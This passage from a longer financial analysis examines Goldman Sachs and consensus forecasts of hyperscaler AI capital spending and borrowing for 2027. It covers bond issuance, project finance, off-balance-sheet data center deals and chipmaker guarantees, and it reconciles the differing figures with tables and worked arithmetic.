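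Hammond based the base case on economic history, assuming that AI would add investment worth 2 to 3 percent of GDP, as the building of the railroads and the car industry once did. With US GDP at roughly $34 trillion in 2027, that is $680 billion to $1 trillion of extra investment. If "extra" means above the $159 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, total capex would be about $840 billion to $1.2 trillion. The $1.1 trillion figure is in the upper half of this rough range, but the consensus of $920 billion is also within it, so the comparison with railroads alone doesn't show that other analysts were too cautious.

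Hammond reached the $1.4 trillion case differently, by estimating how much the companies could pay from their own cash flow and how much more they could borrow in the investment-grade bond market. The figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. It would also be a poor basis for a borrowing forecast, because it already assumes that the companies borrow about as much as investors will lend.

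Analysts' record of underestimating capex is better support for Goldman's view. An earlier Goldman Sachs article noted that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied capex growth of about 20 percent, and that actual growth exceeded 50 percent each time. Vanguard puts growth at 56 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. Tan (2026), in *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think*, mentions two further reasons for the June forecast. Cloud companies' backlogs of signed contracts were growing fast, and customers were using more tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.

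By Hammond's September note, the gap between Goldman's forecast and the consensus had shrunk from $180 billion to $100 billion, and his team expected smaller surprises after that. According to Al Bayan, the team forecast that growth in capital spending would slow from about 100 percent in 2026 to 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028, when spending would reach $1.4 trillion. The team said that shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips, along with restrictions on building data centers, could limit spending.

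### How far did the consensus move?

At the start of 2026, analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend roughly $480 billion that year, according to the bond manager PIMCO. By October the estimate had risen about 65 percent, to $790 billion. The January figure implied growth of just under 20 percent, so analysts had made much the same underestimate for a third year.

Analysts raised their estimates for 2027 by a similar proportion. 赵 reported that Eric Sheridan, who leads Goldman's internet research, calculated that the consensus for 2026 and 2027 combined had risen from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion during the year. Subtracting PIMCO's figure of $480 billion for 2026 from the earlier total implies that in January analysts expected about $660 billion for 2027, a little over half of what Goldman was expecting by September.

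The rating agency Moody's expected capex of $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech's $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026). Moody's follows the debt of six companies, including the neocloud CoreWeave, but it is unclear whether its capex forecast covers the same six. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) includes SpaceX as well as the usual five companies. SpaceX probably explains little of the gap between S&P's forecast and Goldman's, because Sheridan expected it to spend only $31 billion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027 combined.

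The latest consensus estimates of spending are also the highest, at $790 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites them from Visible Alpha, a data service owned by S&P Global.

| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Consensus, from PIMCO | Five hyperscalers | About $480 billion | Not given |
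| Undated | Consensus, from PIMCO | Five hyperscalers | Nearly $690 billion | $870 billion |
| June | Consensus, from Hammond | Hyperscalers | About $750 billion | $920 billion |
| June | Hammond's base case | Hyperscalers | About $750 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Late July | Moody's | Not stated | $785 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |
| 31 July | Bloomberg consensus | Five hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.08 trillion |
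| 27 August | S&P Global Ratings | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Not given | Over $1.3 trillion |
| September | Hammond | Five hyperscalers | About $800 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| October | Visible Alpha consensus | Not stated | $790 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Other analysts' forecasts quickly caught up with Goldman's. Hammond's $1.1 trillion forecast was bold in June but roughly the consensus by the end of July. If Visible Alpha counts about the same companies, his $1.2 trillion forecast also became roughly the consensus within a month.

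Goldman and the consensus now disagree more about later years. In July the Bloomberg consensus was that capex would stay almost flat after 2027, at $1.15 trillion to $1.19 trillion a year until 2030. Hammond expected $1.4 trillion in 2028, and Sheridan's estimate of AI computing capex averages $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. The companies' growing income could soon cover their spending if the consensus is right, but that would take longer on Goldman's numbers.

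### What have the companies said about 2027?

In January, the guidance that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft gave investors about their own spending already totaled more than $640 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, although Fitzgerald had to estimate Microsoft's part. By October, the range was $720 billion to $740 billion. The top of the range was slightly lower than in July because Microsoft had cut its figure from $175 billion to $170 billion after outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Oracle accounts for most of the gap between this range and the $790 billion consensus.

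Fitzgerald described the early guidance for 2027 as qualitative. The nearest thing to a number is in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), which reports that Alphabet's spending is expected to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. That 50 percent increase would be close to the 54 percent that Hammond forecast for all five companies, but it isn't clear that Alphabet itself gave the 2027 figure. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put off further detail until the fourth-quarter results.

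Recent spending makes $1.2 trillion look reachable. Fitzgerald's four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet their guidance, they would need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December. With about $15 billion from Oracle, the five companies would enter 2027 spending roughly $230 billion a quarter. From there, growth of 11 percent a quarter, half the third quarter's rate, would bring the year's total to $1.2 trillion.

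### The economists' wider measure

Goldman's economists prefer to measure AI investment directly, because hyperscaler capex includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out AI investment by many other companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) describes how Joseph Briggs and colleagues measured it, starting from the August consensus of $794 billion for the hyperscalers.

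Goldman subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022 from their total capex, because its equity analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. Vanguard puts the 2022 spending at $159 billion, which would leave about $635 billion. Goldman then added AI spending by other listed US companies, important private companies and foreign companies, especially in Asia. Where it could, it left out finance leases, since another company may already have counted the same hardware as its own capex. The result was about $1 trillion worldwide, so the additions must have come to at least $365 billion.

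Only $581 billion of the total was in the United States, partly because the hyperscalers also build data centers in other countries. Briggs acknowledged that some assumptions were hard to verify. His team checked the result against the profits of companies that supply the AI industry, and against government investment and trade statistics. Both checks gave about the same answer.

In November, Goldman raised its estimate of 2026 spending to $1.1 trillion and forecast $1.8 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The August article had put 2027 spending at 1.3 percent of world GDP, or about $1.5 trillion, so the forecast rose by about $300 billion in three months.

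Goldman expects AI investment relative to GDP to make its biggest year-on-year gain in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reports. Investment would keep rising after that, but by less each year. Hammond's forecast for the hyperscalers is similar. His growth rates imply that their spending rises by about $430 billion in 2027 but only $150 billion in 2028. That slowdown would immediately affect a chipmaker whose sales had been growing by half each year, as well as US economic growth, which depends on the change in investment. But a hyperscaler's need for cash depends on the level of its spending, so it could keep borrowing heavily long after growth has peaked.

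The $1.8 trillion also allows a rough check of AFP's $1.2 trillion figure. If the whole industry borrowed that much in 2027, its borrowing would equal two thirds of global AI investment that year. By the end of November 2026, the industry had already borrowed $599 billion, or 54 percent of that year's investment. It would have to rely more on debt to reach AFP's figure, but the increase isn't large enough to rule the figure out.

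Goldman has published at least two more totals. *Tracking Trillions*, from the bank's research institute, put spending on computing, data centers and power at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.01 trillion in 2027. The estimate starts from the bank's March projections for Nvidia and assumes that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on computing. By September, Hammond expected five companies alone to spend more than this.

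The other total is for US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), Goldman expected this spending to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. An annual rate projects the latest spending over a full year, so it is higher than the calendar-year total when spending is rising. Goldman has used $1.4 trillion for Hammond's high case for 2027, his forecast for 2028 and this US measure, so a headline that gives only the number could mean any of them.

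### How much revenue would the spending need to earn?

Hammond's team estimated that the five companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the coming years to break even. In September, Sheridan built a more detailed model that gives almost the same figure, though the two estimates probably share some assumptions.

Sheridan's model covers $1.73 trillion of capital spending on AI computing by the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027. About $1.21 trillion goes to chips, servers and networking equipment, which he assumes will last five years. The other $518 billion goes to land and buildings, whose cost he spreads over 15 years. In the model, a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $42 billion to build, so the money buys about 41 gigawatts. Each gigawatt then costs $836 million a year to run.

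| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $1.21 trillion over 5 years | $242 billion |
| Land and buildings | $518 billion over 15 years | $35 billion |
| Running costs | 41 gigawatts at $836 million | $34 billion |
| **Revenue needed to break even** | Sum of the three costs | **$311 billion** |
| Pre-tax profit for a 15 percent return | Sheridan's figure | $164 billion |
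| **Revenue needed for a 15 percent return** | Costs plus profit | **$475 billion** |

Sheridan's own totals for 2028 to 2030 were $920 billion to break even and $1.42 trillion for a 15 percent return, or $307 billion and $473 billion a year. The profit target is $129.5 billion a year after tax, which is 15 percent of only half the original outlay, presumably because the equipment loses value as it ages.

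Most of the cost comes from chips wearing out, so the result depends heavily on how long they last. Some sceptics think three years is more realistic, because Nvidia brings out better ones so often. In that case the equipment would cost about $403 billion a year, and the companies would need about $470 billion of revenue to break even. That is as much as they would need for a 15 percent return if the chips lasted five years.

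Breaking even in this sense is also a modest goal. The $307 billion covers depreciation and running costs but not interest or returns to shareholders, and it excludes the $4.14 trillion that Sheridan expected the companies to invest from 2028 to 2030.

The best evidence that the revenue will come is the backlog at the three largest cloud businesses, which stood at $1.69 trillion in mid-2026, up 152 percent in a year. To earn the 15 percent return, those businesses would need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, or 59 percent of the backlog. But the backlog includes some contracts for other services, and a large part of it comes from a few AI labs that can pay only if investors keep funding them.

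There was less evidence of demand from ordinary companies. In Hammond's June data, 54 percent of companies discussed AI and productivity on their earnings calls, but only 2 percent quantified AI's effect on their profits. Hammond's team thought users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns.

### From a cash shortfall to borrowing

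Suppose the company from the earlier example, with $65 billion of operating cash and $100 billion of capex, also pays $5 billion in dividends and buys back $10 billion of shares. Its free cash flow is still minus $35 billion, but it needs $50 billion of outside funding. Stopping the buybacks would reduce the funding it needs to $40 billion.

Alphabet had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, because it generated $42.3 billion of operating cash and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A year earlier, its free cash flow was about $24.5 billion. Higher capex caused $27.4 billion of the decline, and lower operating cash caused the other $6.1 billion. Some of the drop in operating cash may reverse, because Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter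 and was waiting for customers to pay.

Alphabet stopped buying back shares, sold $12.4 billion of new ones and borrowed $28.7 billion. The total, $41.1 billion, was more than four times its shortfall and left $32 billion for dividends, repayments, investments and savings. So one quarter's free cash flow doesn't reliably indicate that quarter's borrowing. But Alphabet may soon use the extra money. To meet its 2026 guidance, it had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. If its operations brought in as much cash as in the third quarter, it would fall short by $21 billion to $31 billion.

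The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell to $7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in ten years, according to 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026). In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative by about $35 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft would have needed free cash flow of $46 billion for the four to break even combined.

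S&P Global Ratings expected all six companies in its report to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029. *Le développement de l'IA coûte si cher à Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta* includes a forecast that the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will be minus $125 billion in 2027.

If that forecast assumes the September consensus of $1.1 trillion of capex, the companies' operations would bring in $975 billion, leaving a shortfall of $125 billion. With Goldman's $1.2 trillion of capex, the shortfall would be $225 billion. Capex would be only 9 percent higher, but the shortfall would be 80 percent larger, because the extra data centers would bring in little cash that year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said a new data center usually takes about two years to start earning revenue.

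Even $225 billion is well below the $400 billion to $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds that Goldman forecast for 2027. Dividends, buybacks and the repayment of old bonds would explain some of the difference. Companies may also borrow before they need the money again, as Alphabet did, and Goldman may expect less cash from operations than the amount used in this calculation.

The shortfall would shrink just as fast if the companies built less. If a lack of power or memory chips held their capex to $1 trillion, operating cash of $975 billion would cover all but $25 billion of it, before dividends and buybacks.

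## How much borrowing does Goldman forecast for 2027?

Goldman's main forecast is that the five hyperscalers will sell $400 billion to $420 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027. In July it expected $250 billion for 2026. People at the bank have given at least four other figures for AI borrowing in 2027, ranging from $275 billion to $740 billion. The figures cover different borrowers and different kinds of debt, so most can't be compared directly or added together.

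| When in 2026 | Who at Goldman | Borrowers | Kinds of debt | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Lynam, credit strategy | Five hyperscalers | Investment-grade bonds, all currencies | $400 billion to $420 billion |
| September | Papai, credit trading | Hyperscalers and chipmakers | Bonds, probably in US dollars only | About $340 billion |
| October | Papai, credit trading | AI-related borrowers | Investment-grade bonds of seven years or less | $275 billion |
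| November | Not named | Not defined | "AI debt" | $740 billion |
| December | Asset management arm | Not defined | "AI-related debt" | Over $600 billion |

### A percentage of capex

Lynam's team multiplies the hyperscalers' expected capex by the share it thinks debt will cover. For a past year, the share is the bonds sold divided by capex. In 2025 the companies sold $108 billion of bonds and spent $405 billion, which gives 26.7 percent. 中财网 reports this as 26 percent, and Lynam rounded it to 27 on the Goldman Sachs podcast. For 2026, $250 billion of bonds and $750 billion of capex give 33 percent.

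Goldman's team assumed that borrowing in 2027 would equal 35 percent of capex. With capex of $1.2 trillion, that gives the $420 billion that 华尔街见闻 reports. At the same percentage, the July figure of about $400 billion implies capex of about $1.14 trillion, which is presumably what "nearly $1.2 trillion" meant at the time.

Most of the predicted increase comes from higher capex. If the debt share stayed at one third, the companies would still sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, so the higher share adds only $20 billion. The change in share had a larger effect on the 2026 forecast, which would have been $200 billion instead of $250 billion at the 2025 share.

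Lynam expected the share to peak in 2027 because the companies' investments take between three months and two years to start earning money. Spending was rising so fast that each year's new data centers cost far more than the previous year's were bringing in.

The 35 percent is a ratio of two totals, not a target that any company has set, and a company can sell bonds in one year to pay for servers in the next. The ratio also depends on how much the companies raise by selling shares. By 22 July 2026, the five had raised $302 billion from shares and bonds together, according to S&P data cited by cnyes. About $194 billion of that came from bonds, so about $110 billion came from shares. If the companies sell fewer shares in 2027 and spend as much as Goldman expects, they will have to find the money elsewhere, most obviously by selling more bonds.

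The 35 percent debt share that Lynam expected at the peak may already be too low. By mid-November the hyperscalers had sold $295 billion of bonds worldwide, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调2027年AI项目融资预期逾八成至5450亿美元* (2026). That is 37 percent of their capex of about $800 billion for the year. The companies may have borrowed early for 2027 and so will need less that year. If they didn't, the forecast of $420 billion looks low.

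Goldman isn't known to have raised that forecast, but in November its credit strategists raised their forecast of AI project finance in 2027 from $300 billion to $545 billion. They argued that highly rated companies had limited room to sell more corporate bonds, so other kinds of financing would have to fund more of the buildout. On that view, the hyperscalers' capex could exceed expectations without a proportional rise in their bond sales.

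### What the main forecast excludes

The forecast covers only bonds that the five companies sell in their own names. It excludes bank loans, leases, off-balance-sheet debt and borrowing by other companies. If Meta plans to sell $10 billion of bonds to build a data center, but then rents one from a developer that has borrowed the same amount, Goldman's total for hyperscaler bonds falls by $10 billion. The industry still has just as much debt, and Meta's rent will repay it. Bond sales of $350 billion in 2027, below the forecast, could therefore mean that the companies built less, or only that they rented more.

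The forecast is also worldwide and gross, meaning that it doesn't subtract repayments of existing debt. Currency matters when comparing it with forecasts for the US bond market. Repayments matter much less, because these companies have few bonds falling due. Papai put the amount due from hyperscalers and chipmakers at only about $45 billion in 2027 and 2028 combined, according to 卜.

### Do Papai's numbers add up?

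Papai's unofficial September estimate of about $340 billion covers chipmakers as well as hyperscalers. The estimate comes with a list of its assumptions, so readers can redo the calculation.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds in all currencies | 37.5% of $930 billion of capex | $349 billion |
| The part sold in US dollars | 70% of $349 billion | $244 billion |
| **US dollar total with chipmakers** | $244 billion plus $50 billion to $75 billion | **$294 billion to $319 billion** |
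| **Worldwide total with chipmakers** | $349 billion plus $50 billion to $75 billion | **$399 billion to $424 billion** |

Papai's figure of $340 billion falls between the two ranges, $21 billion above the top of the dollar range and $59 billion below the bottom of the worldwide range.

He probably meant dollar bonds. He said that $340 billion would be about 40 percent more than in 2026. For 2026, he assumed that debt would fund about 30 percent of capex, that about 80 percent of that debt would be in dollars, and that chipmakers would borrow another $35 billion. With capex of $750 billion to $800 billion, those assumptions give $215 billion to $227 billion of dollar bonds. The middle of the dollar range for 2027 is $307 billion, which is 39 percent above the middle of the 2026 range. On the worldwide measure, growth would be about 54 percent.

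The assumptions reproduce his growth rate but not his total. Leaving the dollar share at 80 percent in 2027 would give a total of $329 billion to $354 billion, which fits his, but growth would then be well over 40 percent. The mismatch may come from rounding, a different starting figure for 2026, or the press account. The safest reading of the estimate is roughly $300 billion to $340 billion in US dollars.

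The capex assumption is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Papai used $930 billion, the midpoint of Goldman's and Bloomberg's forecasts. But the Bloomberg consensus had already reached $1.08 trillion by the end of July, and Hammond's team forecast $1.2 trillion later in September, which puts the midpoint at $1.14 trillion. Papai may have used older numbers or counted fewer companies. With capex of $1.14 trillion and his other assumptions unchanged, dollar sales would be $349 billion to $374 billion.

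His debt share, however, is higher than Lynam's. He expected it to rise to 37.5 percent because he thought the hyperscalers would sell less stock in 2027. Applied to Goldman's $1.2 trillion of capex, that share would give $450 billion of hyperscaler bonds worldwide, $30 billion more than the main forecast. His estimate looks lower than Lynam's mainly because he assumed less spending and seems to have counted only dollar bonds.

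Counting the bond sales of late October and November also makes the rise to $340 billion look smaller. If 80 percent of the hyperscalers' $295 billion was in dollars, they and the chipmakers had sold about $271 billion of dollar bonds by the middle of November. $340 billion would be 25 percent more than that.

### The $275 billion, $740 billion and $600 billion figures

In another note in October, Papai estimated AI-related investment-grade bonds that mature within seven years at $275 billion, cnyes reported. Unlike his September estimate, this one leaves out longer bonds and includes debt secured on chips. He had excluded that debt in September because he considered the deals opaque and their timing hard to predict.

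AI companies had been known mainly for selling long bonds, but chips lose value quickly, so lenders who finance them want their money back within a few years. By October, about $150 billion of chip financing was being prepared or sold, including deals linked to Broadcom, SpaceX and OpenAI. Papai expected AI to make up 20 to 25 percent of short-dated investment-grade debt sold in 2027, up from about 10 percent in 2026. Those percentages imply a total short-dated market of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. If the market was about that size in 2026, AI borrowers' short-dated sales would at least double.

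The $275 billion and the $340 billion can't simply be added, because some debt, such as a five-year bond from Amazon, would count in both. If everything in the $275 billion except the $150 billion of chip deals is also in the $340 billion, and all of those deals close in 2027, the combined total would be about $490 billion.

Goldman's November forecast of $740 billion is harder to interpret. It can't reasonably include all of the $545 billion of project finance that the bank forecast that month. That would leave $195 billion for all other borrowing, and the hyperscalers alone had already sold $295 billion of bonds in 2026.

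It might instead be an estimate made before Goldman raised its project finance forecast. But the older figures for hyperscaler bonds and project finance already come to $720 billion, which would leave too little for chipmakers, neoclouds and everyone else. Or it might exclude project finance, in which case the other borrowers would raise $320 billion, and adding project finance would bring the industry's total to almost $1.3 trillion.

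The growth rate somewhat supports this last reading. Industry-wide borrowing may reach nearly $680 billion in 2026, so a total of $740 billion in 2027 would be only 9 percent higher. Goldman expects global AI investment to grow by more than 60 percent, and such slow growth in borrowing would be odd when the companies are running out of spare cash. The $740 billion therefore probably excludes a large part of the industry's debt, though this is an inference from Goldman's other numbers.

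The lowest of the broad figures, over $600 billion, comes from the asset management arm's outlook for 2027, which Free Press Journal covered on 3 December. That figure would be strangely low for a 2027 forecast, so it may refer to 2026 or be a round minimum. The outlook warns investors that they may own the same AI risk through shares, bonds and private funds at once, a warning that didn't require a precise estimate of issuance.

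### The forecast for the whole bond market

In its credit outlook of 18 November, Goldman forecast that AI borrowing would drive the global supply of corporate debt to a record in 2027, 金融界 reported. It forecast a gross investment-grade supply of $2.4 trillion in the United States and €900 billion in Europe, both also records.

In February the bank forecast $2.1 trillion of US investment-grade sales for 2026, up from an earlier $1.9 trillion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Raises US High-Grade Debt Sales View to $2.1 Trillion* (2026). It also raised its European forecast for 2026 from €725 billion to €850 billion. The 2027 forecasts are higher than these by 14 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Europe.

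Papai's currency shares imply that hyperscalers would account for roughly $94 billion of the extra $300 billion in the United States, or a little under a third. If they sell 70 percent of their $420 billion of bonds in dollars, their dollar sales would be $294 billion, compared with $200 billion for 2026, which is 80 percent of the $250 billion expected that year. Chip and data center deals would probably account for some of the rest, because bankers sell part of that debt as investment-grade bonds. Ordinary companies replacing old bonds could also account for much of it.

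Borrowers would repay about $1.25 trillion of old bonds, so net supply in the US investment-grade market would be $1.15 trillion, less than half of gross sales. The hyperscalers' $294 billion would be about 12 percent of gross sales but 22 to 26 percent of net supply, because they have so little to repay.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table below applies Lynam's method to a range of assumptions. The $0.9 trillion capex figure is close to Papai's assumption and to the June consensus of about $920 billion. The $1.4 trillion figure is Goldman's high case, also from June, as summarised in *Goldman* (Langer, 2026).

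| Hyperscaler capex in 2027 | 30% from debt | 35% from debt | 40% from debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 trillion | $270 billion | $315 billion | $360 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $360 billion | **$420 billion** | $480 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $420 billion | $490 billion | $560 billion |

Even the highest result, $560 billion, is less than half of AFP's $1.2 trillion.

A 10 percent change in either capex or the debt share changes borrowing by 10 percent, but capex affects the result more because forecasters have disagreed about it more widely and have repeatedly had to raise their estimates. At a 35 percent debt share, raising capex from $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion adds $175 billion of bonds. With capex at $1.2 trillion, raising the debt share from 30 to 40 percent adds $120 billion.

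By late 2026 the lowest capex row, $0.9 trillion, had become unlikely. The five companies were on course to enter 2027 spending about $230 billion a quarter, or $920 billion a year, so they would have to cut back slightly to spend that little. Without that row, capex ranges from $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion and changes borrowing by only $140 billion, not much more than the debt share does.

The table also treats capex and the debt share as independent, although in practice higher spending tends to raise the share. In Goldman's main forecast, $420 billion of the $1.2 trillion in capex comes from bonds and $780 billion from other sources, mostly the companies' own cash. A new data center brings in little money in its first year, so the $780 billion would hardly grow if the companies built more. If they spent $1.4 trillion and covered the extra cost with bonds, they would sell $620 billion of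 bonds, not the $490 billion in the table. If they spent $1 trillion and cut only their borrowing, they would sell $220 billion, not the $350 billion that a constant 35 percent share would give.

Those are extreme cases, because the companies can also sell shares, stop buybacks or lease more. Recent borrowing falls between them. From 2025 to 2026, capex rose by about $395 billion and bond sales by at least $187 billion, or about 47 cents for each extra dollar of capex. If that continues, another $400 billion of capex in 2027 would add about $190 billion of bonds and bring the hyperscalers' total to roughly $485 billion. That would be 40 percent of their capex and $65 billion more than Goldman's main forecast, which assumes the same capex.

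## How much could be financed off the companies' balance sheets?

In November 2026, Goldman forecast that AI projects would raise $545 billion of project finance in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of $300 billion. That is more than the $420 billion of bonds it expected the five hyperscalers to sell in their own names. Nearly 60 percent of the project finance would pay for chips, although lenders had provided only $48 billion for chips in 2026 as of mid-November. Some estimates put tech companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at about $3 trillion, but most of that is future rent and equipment orders, which are not debt.

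### How a separate company borrows for a data center

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a new company to build or buy a data center. They put in some of their own money, and the company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds and insurers. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Once the data center opens, the new company uses the rent to repay its lenders. The BIS is owned by central banks and, unlike Goldman, does not compete for these deals.

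Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Investors contribute $2 billion, and the project company borrows the other $8 billion at 6 percent, which it repays over 15 years in equal instalments of about $824 million a year. If a hyperscaler pays $1 billion a year in rent, the project company has about $176 million a year left after paying its lenders to cover its running costs and pay its owners.

The $8 billion does not appear as the hyperscaler's debt, but the hyperscaler must pay the rent much as it would repay a loan, so the BIS economists call the arrangement "shadow borrowing". They warn that the project company could struggle to refinance its debt if private lenders pulled back, and that the hyperscaler might have to pay out on guarantees.

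The lease reaches the hyperscaler's balance sheet when it begins. US accounting rules then require the tenant to record a liability for the rent, discounted because a payment years away is worth less than one today. At a 6 percent discount rate, 15 years of rent at $1 billion a year would add about $9.7 billion. A four-year lease at the same rent would add only $3.5 billion, unless the tenant was reasonably certain to extend it. This smaller liability is one reason Moody's thought shorter leases and guarantees hid some of the risk, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Lease Risks Hidden From Tech Giants’ Books*.

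### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* describes it as a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, funded by private credit. The venture was the most visible part of the roughly $65 billion that hyperscalers had raised off their balance sheets. Meta kept 20 percent of the venture, which it announced in October 2025, and funds managed by Blue Owl took the other 80 percent. The venture owns the campus, and Meta agreed to rent all of it.

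Meta's first leases last only four years, with options to extend. In the $10 billion example, the project company would still owe about $6.5 billion after four years, and it might not find another tenant for so large a site. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves in that period and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

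According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors newsletter, 2026), Meta has recorded no liability for this guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. The newsletter puts all of Meta's guarantees at $28 billion, slightly more than Hyperion's cost, though some may relate to other projects. A guarantee like this leaves Meta with much of the risk that the campus loses value, even though another company owns most of it.

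### Lending against chips

A project company can also borrow to buy chips and rent them out. These loans are shorter than those for buildings because chips lose value quickly. Nobody knows what today's chips will sell for in 2030, and Goldman Sachs lists the useful life of chips among the most critical assumptions in its estimates of AI spending.

Suppose a project company borrows $4 billion to buy chips and rents them to an AI company for four years. The rent repays $3 billion of the loan, and the project company has to sell the chips to repay the last $1 billion. If they sell for only $400 million, the lenders lose $600 million. If the chipmaker has guaranteed a resale value of $1 billion, the chipmaker bears that loss instead.

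樊 reported that the Federal Reserve found that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main kind of AI chip, often give such guarantees. Chip designers and hyperscalers also often buy shares in the borrowers. A chipmaker can therefore own part of a customer, guarantee the customer's financing and book the sale of the chips. Its losses would tend to come at the same time, since a fall in demand for AI computing would hurt the customer, the chips' resale price and the chipmaker's new sales.

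Some guarantees cover more than the resale value. In May 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion chip financing for the AI company Anthropic, according to 东方财富网. The lenders depend on Broadcom's credit at least as much as on Anthropic's credit or the chips' value.

### How Goldman arrived at $545 billion

Goldman's credit strategists started from the data center capacity that companies have already planned, according to Sina Finance's *高盛突然上调这么多AI融资预期，依据到底靠谱吗？* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-generated. They multiplied that capacity, measured in megawatts of electrical power, by a cost per megawatt, then assumed that project finance would cover a certain share of the cost.

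| | Buildings and power connections | Chips and other computing equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed US cost per megawatt | $15 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Share financed | 45% to 50% | 30% for hyperscalers, 45% for others | Not given |
| Raised in 2026 by mid-November | About $102 billion | $48 billion | About $150 billion |
| Forecast for 2027 | $225 billion | $320 billion | $545 billion |
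| Forecast compared with 2026 so far | 2.2 times | 6.7 times | 3.6 times |

The assumptions are consistent with the totals. To raise $225 billion for buildings, companies would need to finance 30 to 33 gigawatts of capacity. The chips for those buildings would cost $750 billion to $833 billion. The $320 billion raised for chips would be 38 to 43 percent of that, between the two shares Goldman assumed for chips. The cost of $40 billion per gigawatt is also close to the $42 billion in Sheridan's model.

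This calculation also gives a rough idea of who would borrow. For the average share to reach 38 to 43 percent, borrowers other than hyperscalers would have to account for $210 billion to $285 billion of the $320 billion. That assumes companies finance buildings and chips for the same amount of capacity in 2027, which may not happen because chips are installed last. Still, most of the chip lending would probably go to neoclouds, AI labs and other companies with weaker credit than Amazon or Microsoft.

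At the start of 2026, Goldman forecast $76 billion of AI project finance for the year, but borrowers had raised about twice that by mid-November. However, most of that money went to buildings, so the year's results are weak evidence of whether lenders would provide nearly seven times as much for chips.

### Will chipmakers guarantee enough of the debt?

Lenders are reluctant to rely on chips as collateral, so a borrower with weak credit often needs a guarantee from the chipmaker. 东方财富网 reported doubts about whether chipmakers would provide enough guarantees for Goldman's forecast to come true.

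In August, Nvidia and several institutions, including Goldman, launched a $500 billion platform for financing chips. Nvidia offered to guarantee up to 25 percent of each deal, but after three months the platform had completed none. Lenders wanted a larger guarantee and pointed to Broadcom's, which covered 86 percent of the Anthropic deal.

If all the chip borrowers other than hyperscalers needed guarantees, those guarantees would total $53 billion to $71 billion at Nvidia's 25 percent and $180 billion to $244 billion at Broadcom's percentage. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's existing guarantees totaled about $118 billion. Most of that is probably one guarantee, described by Cape Fear Advisors, of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio. That guarantee covers the tenant's failure to pay, not the resale value of chips. Nvidia's other guarantees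 may therefore total only about $13 billion.

Kress said Nvidia would be strict about future guarantees but would still help some very strong customers with financing. That only partly answers the objection, because lenders are least likely to insist on a guarantee for the strongest customers. Goldman's strategists warned that guarantees often last for years after the chipmaker has booked the revenue, and that rating agencies had noticed the risk building up across deals.

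Goldman also acknowledged that stricter terms had slowed project finance in the fourth quarter and that the backlog of unfinished deals was growing. If those deals close in 2027, they will add to that year's total. Papai's October estimate of $150 billion of chip financing already sold or in preparation suggests that much more will follow the $48 billion completed. But $150 billion is less than half of $320 billion, and some of those deals could close before the end of 2026.

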